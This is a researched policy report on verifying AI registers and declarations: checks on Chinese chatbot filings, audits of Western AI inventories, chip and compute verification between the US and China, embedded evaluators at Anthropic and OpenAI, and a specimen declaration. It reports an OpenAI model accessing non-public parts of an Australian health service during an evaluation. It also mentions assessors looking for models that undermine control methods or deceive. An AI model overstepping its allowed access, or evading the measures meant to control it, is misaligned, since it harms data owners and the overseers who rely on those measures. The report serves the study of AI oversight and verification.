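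### Step five: test whether listed models follow the rules

A register can also go out of date while still listing every service, if the model behind a service is no longer the one officials tested. Pi and colleagues report that companies must notify the authorities within ten working days when any filed information changes. In September and October 2026, the CAC announced one change among more than 1,100 filed services. Developers update their models much more often than that. Perhaps updates don't count as changes, or companies don't report them, or the CAC announces only some changes.

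The simplest tests need no expertise in AI. The analyst opens each app in the sample and checks whether it displays a model name and a filing number, whether the number matches that model in the list, and whether images generated by the app carry the required label. If an app displays a number that belongs to an unrelated model, the analyst has found a violation and probably an unlisted service.

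Testing what a chatbot will say takes more care. The obvious test is against a national standard that Pi and colleagues describe as the working benchmark for filing large models. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, has translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures when companies compete fiercely and replace models quickly.

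A tester would put the same questions to each chatbot in Chinese on several days and note the version each time. Some questions should be politically sensitive and others ask for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a poison. If a developer also offers its model for download, the tester could put the same questions to the downloaded copy. If that copy answers and the public chatbot refuses, the restriction is probably in the service built around the model.

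The political questions are the better test of enforcement, because content comes first in the official tests. The advocacy group Human Rights in China finds in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape how Chinese AI systems are designed and run. A filed chatbot that talked freely about a banned subject would suggest nobody had tested it properly.

A test that finds no violations also doesn't rule them out. A chatbot that refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a test could still comply with up to about 1% of such requests.

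### What auditors found in open societies

Auditors have found large gaps in registers that democracies set up to inform their own citizens, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that a government is hiding something.

American federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. It found that five were comprehensive and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

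The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, although the requirement had been in development since 2020 and, according to FedScoop, Congress had written it into law in 2022. Agency officials told GAO (2026) that they couldn't determine the reason for the delay because the staff responsible had moved on and left too little documentation.

Some omissions from the American register are lawful. The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication, so the public could see at most 61. An outsider who sampled the IRS's actual uses would estimate that the register covers at most 48% of them, even if the IRS had broken no rules. GAO's auditors could explain the gap because they had access to the full inventory.

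British departments had registered fewer than ten algorithmic tools in 2022. The government made registration mandatory for central departments in February 2024, and there were about 80 records by 2025, according to Pi and colleagues. A department faces no penalty for failing to register a tool and can still use it. Without a count of the tools in use, nobody can say whether 80 is most of them or a small fraction. The register also includes unnecessary entries, such as the science department's chatbot for answering its own staff's personnel questions.

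The Dutch national algorithm register can be compared with the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in Central Government*, for which the Court asked 70 government bodies about their AI. In a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, senators citing the report said that only 5% of the high-risk systems were in the register. The true figure may have been lower. In a reply published by the Dutch Senate, the government pointed out that ministries had assessed themselves at short notice, so they may have forgotten some systems.

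According to another parliamentary document, ministries then agreed to register at least all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Letter from the State Secretary* (2025) reports that the register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 in September. This doesn't show how much of the original gap had closed, because the register also includes algorithms that are not high-risk. The state secretary decided against introducing a legal duty to register for the time being, but asked the government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness.

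### Telling design limits, neglect and selection apart

When a service is missing from a register, the analyst should first check whether anyone had a duty to list it. If all the missing items fit an exemption, such as the one in China's generative AI measures for AI that is not offered to the public, the gap is a limit of the register's design. The analyst should still check when the exemption appeared and what was moved into it afterwards, since the Soviet Union once tried to exclude tanks from a treaty by assigning them to its naval forces.

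Neglect tends to leave haphazard gaps in a register. Harmless and even flattering items go missing along with embarrassing ones, some entries shouldn't be there, and officials contradict each other or can't explain what happened. The gaps often shrink when somebody complains, as seems to have happened in the Netherlands.

If a government deliberately leaves entries out of its AI register, the omissions should serve its interests. The economist Luis Martínez looked for a similar pattern in GDP figures in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), comparing the growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more economic growth, and the difference was larger where they had more reason to exaggerate. Careless statisticians would presumably make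 mistakes in both directions. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% could be reported as 2.7%.

An analyst can check whether services that caused scandals are missing from a register more often than chance would predict. Suppose that 20 of 200 sampled services recently caused a scandal, and that 20 of the 200 are missing from the register. If the omissions were random, about two of the missing services would have caused a scandal. If 12 had, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. There might still be an innocent reason, such as scandals forcing those companies to close before they finished filing.

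Martínez had figures from many countries over many years, but an analyst with one register and three or four omissions usually can't tell whether they were deliberate or the result of neglect. A government can make deliberate omissions look like neglect by giving the office that keeps the register too few staff to find what the government would rather not publish.

The procedure is also better at finding neglect than concealment. Every item in the analyst's sample comes from an app store, an advertisement or some other public source, so its owner wasn't hiding it. A model that a government had kept secret would be missing from both the register and the sample, so it wouldn't affect the estimated coverage.

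## Checking AI declarations from outside the country

Suppose the United States declares that its developers test their most capable models before using them, and China doesn't believe it. Chinese analysts can't check this by sampling app stores, because some of those models may never reach the public. The analysts would need evidence from data centres, chips or people inside the companies.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options. Its twelve Chinese and Western authors wrote it for the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between scientists from both sides. They draw lessons from past cooperation, examine how governance goals can become concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three approaches they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. As the names suggest, a rival could rely on institutions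 that supervise developers, on technical proof of what a computer did, or on monitoring built into chips and data centres. The authors consider the three complementary and caution that some mechanisms are much less mature than others.

Domestic regulators are an obvious base for the oversight approach because they already collect information from developers, though most of it is self-reported. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all have self-reporting requirements, but holds that these don't replace external verification.

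*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that outsiders might be able to check. One is that a data centre only runs finished models and does not train new ones. Another is that the model in use is the same one that passed a given test. No public register entry in China or the EU makes a claim like these.

Amodo also cites a precedent for rivals who don't yet trust each other's instruments. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side could see how well the other's methods worked. Two years later, both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. Shih and colleagues similarly want research on AI verification that both sides can trust.

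### What a rival could confirm

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of declared computing into two tasks. B has to confirm that A produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that the models have the properties A claims, such as a score on a safety test. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would include most frontier models but not, for example, a travel company's chatbot.

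Registers could give B an initial list of developers. But an entry would also need to include the model's exact version, where it was trained, on how many chips and for how long to support the technical checks. The table shows which methods could confirm these facts.

| Declared fact | Outside evidence | How ready it is | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre's location and rough size | Satellite images, power use, customs and financial records | Governments can use it now | Little that A could expect to keep secret |
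| Number of chips at a site | Inspectors and cameras | Could start at once if A agreed | The site's layout and total computing power |
| Chips are still in the declared region | Signals from the chips | Needs new or modified hardware | Only a general location |
| What the chips were doing | Computing records, repeated calculations, monitoring devices | Early pilots | Code and data, unless the equipment keeps them confidential |
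| The tested model is the one in use | Protected areas inside chips | Basic versions are close, but may not resist a determined state | Very little, if the protection holds |
| Staff followed the declared procedure | Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start soon | Anything the employees know |

### Watching data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which B could use without A's permission. B could look for data centres in satellite images, estimate their power use, follow chips through customs records, examine large payments and encourage insiders to come forward. Infrared images are useful because AI chips give off a lot of heat.

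States can use estimates of a site's power use to check how many chips a rival has declared there. Suppose state A declares a site with 10,000 chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. The site should draw about 15 megawatts. If state B's analysts estimate 45 megawatts, A may have understated the number of chips, or other equipment may share the site. If they estimate 15 megawatts, the declaration looks plausible, but B still doesn't know whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

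Specialists disagree about how far B could rely on this to find undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips. They expect that secret data centres may be hard to spot and that many smaller sites will be able to train one model together. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement to other methods.

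Scher and Thiergart seem to have the better argument for the future, because a method that finds only very large buildings becomes less useful as training spreads across smaller ones. Satellites would still help B check a site that A has declared. All of these methods can be evaded, so B would want several that don't share a weakness.

### Counting chips and their work

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so B could track the chips from the factory, much as American officials tracked Russian missiles from Votkinsk. Inspectors would count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to detect any that left. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, but only if A let the inspectors in. A would also have to account for the chips it bought before the counting started.

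*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the number of operations used to train a model. The two countries would rely on tracking chips to check that nobody exceeded the limit.

Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it messages and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of that server. B would learn roughly where the chip was without sending anyone into the building. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip that identifies it, and current chips probably don't protect such keys well enough against a government.

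A rival can know where a state's chips are without knowing what they have been used for. To check their use, researchers propose "compute accounting", in which the state keeps a record of each chip's work, the rival checks the record, and the state then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

An invented example shows how complete the record would have to be. A data centre has 20,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In a year the site can perform

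20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

If B can confirm what the chips did for 90% of that time, the remaining 10% amounts to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That isn't enough to train a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but it is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk. To rule out a model at the EU threshold, B would have to confirm about 96% of the site's work. It would have to do the same for every other large site, because A could combine unexplained hours from several sites.

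B could check the record by repeating a sample of the calculations. If A says that a particular program and dataset produced a model, rerunning part of the program should give the same result. But A won't send its code to B, so the two sides would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Monitoring equipment could provide further evidence. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification:

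- Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. This would give B the clearest view, but both sides would have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. The two sides would vet the devices together.
- Sensors could measure power use and similar signals inside the building, to show whether the declared work adds up to what the chips actually did.

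An advantage of taps and sensors is that A could add them to its existing data centres. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

A simpler device could support a narrower claim, such as a declaration by A that a site only serves chatbot users. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires very little. A could therefore divide the site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to see the cables but not the code, so A would reveal much less than it would by letting B repeat its calculations.

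### Confirming a test result

If state A declares that a model refused to help with a chemical weapon, state B needs to know that A tested the same model A now uses. A hash could identify the model, but B would need a trustworthy way to compute it inside A's data centre. Some chips already have protected areas that run only approved code and hide their data from outsiders. B could run its test on A's model in such an area, in principle without either side seeing the other's secrets.

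Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They also point out that the science of testing is still young.

### Asking the people who built it

Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology and can cover claims that chip records could not settle, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. Financial regulators have used rewards to encourage whistleblowers, and Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 it led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch, which had misused customers' money, and to whistleblower awards of $83 million.

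An employee in Shenzhen who reported a secret military project to Washington would be taking a much greater risk than a banker in New York, and A might well call it espionage. Regular interviews could help, because inspectors would speak to every engineer on a list, so nobody would have to volunteer. The results would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal they were. Interviews are also hard to limit, because an engineer who knows about a violation also knows how the model works, and A might fear that its technology would be revealed too.

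### How soon this could work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is fairly optimistic about verification. Its 2025 report made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. The Initiative says they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The two views are compatible, because neither the Initiative nor Scher and Thiergart expect the equipment to become available unless governments pay for it and admit inspectors.

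Some of the work has begun. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips, using network taps. Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in sounding hopeful, so the attackers' results will be better evidence than its own account. Even a good result on one rack would be weak evidence that monitoring would work at a site with 20,000 chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

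### Auditing the regulator

B could avoid many of these difficulties by checking A's regulator. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asks how countries could harmonise their domestic rules so that governments could be sure nobody was secretly training an unsafe frontier model. Outsiders already assess national regulators in civil aviation.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited governments' supervision of aviation since 1999. Its auditors examine whether a state has adequate aviation laws, a regulator with enough qualified inspectors, proper procedures for licensing pilots and airlines, and a record of finding and fixing safety problems. These points are close to the first three claims B wants to establish about AI: that a rule exists, that a named body can enforce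 it, and that the body does enforce it.

The auditors work through several hundred standard questions and ask for evidence, such as inspection files. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies them, and ICAO publishes the scores. In 2006 aviation chiefs agreed that ICAO should also name any state that hadn't consented to publication by March 2008, so that others would know which states had stayed silent.

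Bad results can lead other countries to impose restrictions. In 2015 ICAO found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

An auditor who visited China's internet regulator could ask how many people test chatbots, what training they have, and how often they send a model back. The auditor could also read a sample of files without publishing the test questions or banned keyword lists. Foreign governments would then know roughly how often the regulator rejects models, which the public lists don't show. In the EU, an auditor could find out which national authorities have enough staff. In the United States, an auditor would have trouble finding a federal body to audit, because developers don't need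 a licence. American supervision could therefore score badly even if every American developer were careful.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose using this approach for AI. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI models. Countries would write the international standards into their own laws, and the organisation would judge whether each country enforced them. Certified countries could then refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling that country specialised chips.

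Those penalties would probably work better on smaller states than on the two main rivals. Thailand had to satisfy the auditors because its airlines needed to land in other countries. China and the United States have large markets and could retaliate against anyone who excluded their products. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so the threat of new restrictions would have less force. Between those two, the main benefit of certification would be the information auditors collected.

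Regulators would accept an audit more readily than developers would accept an inspection, because an auditor can judge a testing office without seeing a model's weights. But ICAO's founding convention covers only civil aircraft, excluding military, customs and police aircraft, and Trager and colleagues' proposal is also limited to civilian AI.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American developers have recently given outsiders closer access than any regulator is known to have. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

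*Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove agreed categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

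The first results of such access show that a public statement can give readers the wrong impression even if it is correct. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

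More importantly, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed it.

Outsiders have to take much of an AI declaration on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees over eleven weeks and took no payment, though they used free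 access to the company's models.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access.

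Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each assessor, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds about that model. It will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

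OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil the promise.

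The ban on publishing findings about internal models matters most to a rival state, because public registers already omit those models and the published report would omit them too.

### Whether a rival would believe the assessors

A Chinese official has some reason to believe METR, because it published conclusions that were awkward for its host and disclosed how much evidence the host had removed. An assessor hired to reassure people would have had little reason to do either. If METR later reported that Anthropic had followed its safety rules, the earlier criticism would make that report more credible.

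The official would also see that the assessors are American researchers, working under American law at the invitation of an American company. The company chooses whom to admit and can end a voluntary arrangement. METR's independence from Anthropic doesn't make it independent of the US government. If the government ordered both to keep quiet about a military project, a reader in Beijing couldn't tell.

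In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls for tests that third parties run and others can repeat, and for records that show whether anyone has altered them. She argues that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. A Chinese reader could check such evidence without trusting the people who collected it. It would work better for a claim such as "this model produced this answer" than for METR's estimate of how fast research is accelerating, which depends on interviews and judgement.

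China could instead ask to place its own expert on the team. American officials would be unlikely to agree soon, since their June 2026 order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of its models.

For now, the assessors' reports are probably more useful to a rival for their criticisms than for their reassurances. China has little reason to think that METR invented a finding that a company crossed a threshold, but it may suspect that evidence of problems was removed from a favorable report.

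### Good rules and bad conduct

An audit can establish that a regulator is competent, but not that companies obey it. The United States scored above 90% in a 2007 audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its regulator later approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that employees had misled the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software.

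Defenders of audits can reply that they make each later filing better evidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, a filing raised B's belief only from 50% to 51%. Suppose the suspected violator is a company, and an audit shows that A's regulator really does test models. B might then reckon that a violating company would get its filing accepted with probability 0.50 instead of the earlier 0.90. An accepted filing would now raise B's belief that the company complies to

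0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.25) ≈ 66%.

One audit would improve the evidence from hundreds of filings, unlike an inspection of a data centre, which covers only that site.

The reply works if B is worried about careless or dishonest companies, because A's government wants to catch them too. It fails if B suspects the government, because A could run an excellent civilian regulator and never send it to the army's laboratory. B would then have to look at computing hardware. A chip count covers military projects as well as chatbots, but only if it includes the army's data centres.

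## Designing an exchange that rivals could accept

The United States and China have already begun to build an exchange. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led the session.

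In New York that weekend, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably helped, since the 2024 Geneva talks had run into that dispute. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

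Each government then published its own version. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would do so "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it.

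Neither version explains how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. According to Beijing Daily, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, which she didn't name.

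In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

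Bessent went further the next day, saying the two governments agree that neither should start a major military operation unless a person is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Beijing may accept Bessent's description, but Washington would find it hard to hold China to a promise that only an American official has stated.

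The Xinhua account doesn't mention a separate November session of the dialogue either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What became of earlier proposals

In a 2021 CNAS paper on AI and international stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that rivals could say more about how they test military AI, declare some areas off limits to autonomous vehicles and keep humans in control of nuclear launches. They also wanted an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships passing close to each other, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

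Presidents took up human control in Lima in 2024 and, if Bessent is right, in Shenzhen. The new incident channel only partly resembles the 1972 agreement, because the published texts contain no rules of behaviour. An American officer could use the channel to report that a drone had strayed, but the texts set no limit on how close a drone may come.

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop in 2023 that produced six ideas: crisis hotlines, sharing information on incidents, published descriptions of models, labels on AI-generated content, joint attempts to find flaws in models, and sharing datasets and tests. Domestic regulators have since adopted some of these for their own reasons. California requires reports on new frontier models, and China requires labels on generated images. The hotline needed the agreement of two presidents, because no company or regulator could set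 one up alone.

The UN's disarmament research institute has consulted states on measures of this kind. One condition in Ioana Puscas's study for the institute was that the parties develop a measure jointly. The incident channel meets this condition, at least on paper, but no national register does.

Miotto proposes the Vienna Document as a model for military AI. Much of it would be hard to transfer because it has states count troops and tanks and then visit them. Its procedure for asking about unusual activity would transfer more easily, since governments can ask about software too.

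Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published a proposal for governments to exchange the results of their model evaluations. Bessent's speech was instead about sharing methods, which may be more useful to a suspicious rival. If China told Washington that a chatbot had scored 98% on a safety test, Washington would have to trust the score, but if China handed over the test, American officials could run it themselves on any Chinese model they could access. However, developers who obtained the questions could train their models to pass.

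### Public or confidential

More people would check declarations if they were published. Few of the officials who can see the restricted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention seem to read them. A journalist or a competing company might quickly notice that a published AI declaration had left out a well-known chatbot.

A government will admit more in private than in public. It might tell a rival that it had sent back a third of the models it reviewed, but refuse to tell its own newspapers. Some items are also useless or dangerous to publish, such as the duty officer's telephone number or the flaw that let a model escape.

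An AI exchange could divide its contents much as New START did, publishing rules, responsible bodies and totals while keeping everything about named companies private. The governments should also publish the date each declaration arrived, which would let everyone see who was late without revealing anything sensitive.

When a text is confidential, each side can tell the public something different about what it agreed, a risk that Shenzhen illustrates. The two governments would do better to sign one short text in both languages.

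### Rules, authorities, systems or incidents

Rules are the easiest to declare but add the least information, since analysts can already read most of them. A list of the rules in force would still save some work, especially if it included the number of unpublished rules.

Identifying the responsible authorities is probably the best place to start. Telling a rival which office can shut down a public AI service reveals almost nothing of military value and could save hours in an emergency. It would also settle a question that the foreign ministry left open in its October answer.

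Information about systems is harder to exchange. Both sides would reject a list of named military models, but they might accept totals. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The number of models a regulator has reviewed and sent back seems to fit.

Incident reporting matters most and is the hardest part to agree on. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The published texts do not make clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

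Washington might not have known in time, because a developer learns of such an incident first and U.S. state laws usually give it days to report. A government that promised to warn a rival within a day would first have to require its companies to report to the federal government, rather than a state office, in less than a day.

### Fixed dates or events

If both governments must hand over a declaration by a fixed date, such as 15 January, anyone can see the next day whether they did. Regular exchanges also give officials practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

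A twice-yearly form is too slow for an emergency, so an exchange also needs notices of events. But if no notice arrives, a rival can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported it. A simple remedy is the nil return, a written statement in each regular declaration that no reportable incident occurred. A rival can later prove a nil return false, which it can't do with silence.

An early warning is much more useful than a late explanation. Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on the 28th, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By then, other governments could learn little about Soviet candour from the announcement.

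The same reasoning can be put in numbers, again invented. State B finds an AI agent from state A inside its hospitals' computers and thinks it 30% likely that A sent it on purpose. B reckons that a government that had lost control of an agent would warn B before B noticed with probability 0.5. A deliberate attacker would do so with probability only 0.05, because a warning helps the victim defend itself. If A did warn B early, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

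(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 4%.

If no warning came, the chance rises to 45%. If B then telephones and A says it was an accident, B's estimate stays at about 45%, because an attacker would say the same. A channel that A uses only to answer complaints would therefore do little to prevent a misunderstanding.

### Common definitions

Two governments that use different names for the technology in their publications will have some trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argues that they have no shared criteria for when to notify each other or how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

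A 1971 American–Soviet agreement offers a model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement defined these incidents by what they might lead to, a government didn't have to establish the cause before notifying the other side.

An AI version might cover any event in which an AI system enters or disrupts computers in the other country without its own government's authorisation, or in which a developer can't stop a system that is able to do so. The Australian case would have counted if the computers had been Chinese, but a chatbot insulting a foreign leader would not count. The definition has an obvious gap in that it excludes attacks a government authorised. But no government would report its own espionage, so a wider definition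 would mostly produce false reports that nothing had happened.

The form should also define "refused". Chinese companies can adjust a failing chatbot and try again, so China could truthfully declare that it had refused nobody. The form should therefore count models sent back for changes. The United States could declare only how many models had gone through its voluntary review.

### Questions and silence

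A right of query lets each side ask about the other's declaration and expect a reply by a set deadline. Questions about a declaration are less urgent than questions about troops under the Vienna Document, so a two-week deadline would probably be enough.

A quota would stop either government from overwhelming the other with questions, and would make routine questions less insulting. Suppose each side may ask 20 questions a round. American officials could pick 18 entries at random from China's list of generative AI services and ask when each was last tested and how many times Chinese officials sent it back, leaving two questions for anything that looked odd. China couldn't know in advance which entries they would pick. It could still make up the answers, but it would have to keep them consistent with each other, with later declarations and with the companies' public statements.

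The parties should agree beforehand on how to treat an unanswered question. The state that asked it could send a reminder, then get a meeting within a fixed number of days, and then have the right to publish the question and the fact that it went unanswered. The right to ask questions would be worthless if the parties ignored silence, but treating silence as proof of a violation would repeat the mistake American officials made about Iraq.

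No rule can make a government answer a call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls would at least show whether the line works and somebody is on duty. American and Soviet operators tested their 1963 hotline every hour.

### A specimen declaration

In the one-page declaration below, State A and all the figures are invented. "Now" means a rival could check the line from public sources or with a telephone call. "With access" means A would have to let someone see files, staff or equipment.

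| Line | State A's answer | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Period covered and date delivered | July to December 2027; 15 January 2028 | Now |
| 2. Body that can stop a public AI service | Internet regulator, under Article 12 of the AI law | Now |
| 3. Duty officer for AI incidents | Telephone number, staffed day and night | Now |
| 4. Body that approves military AI | Weapons review board, under the defence minister | With access |
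| 5. Published rules in force | Four, with titles and dates | Now |
| 6. Unpublished rules in force | Two, both military | Not checkable |
| 7. Public services approved | 118 | Now |
| 8. Other applications | 28 sent back for changes, 15 withdrawn, 9 refused | With access |
| 9. Frontier models used only inside their developers | Three | With access |
| 10. Military systems reviewed | 11 approved, one refused | Not checkable |
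| 11. Serious incidents | Two, one of them already notified | With access |
| 12. Changes since the last declaration | One new rule; six public services closed | Now |
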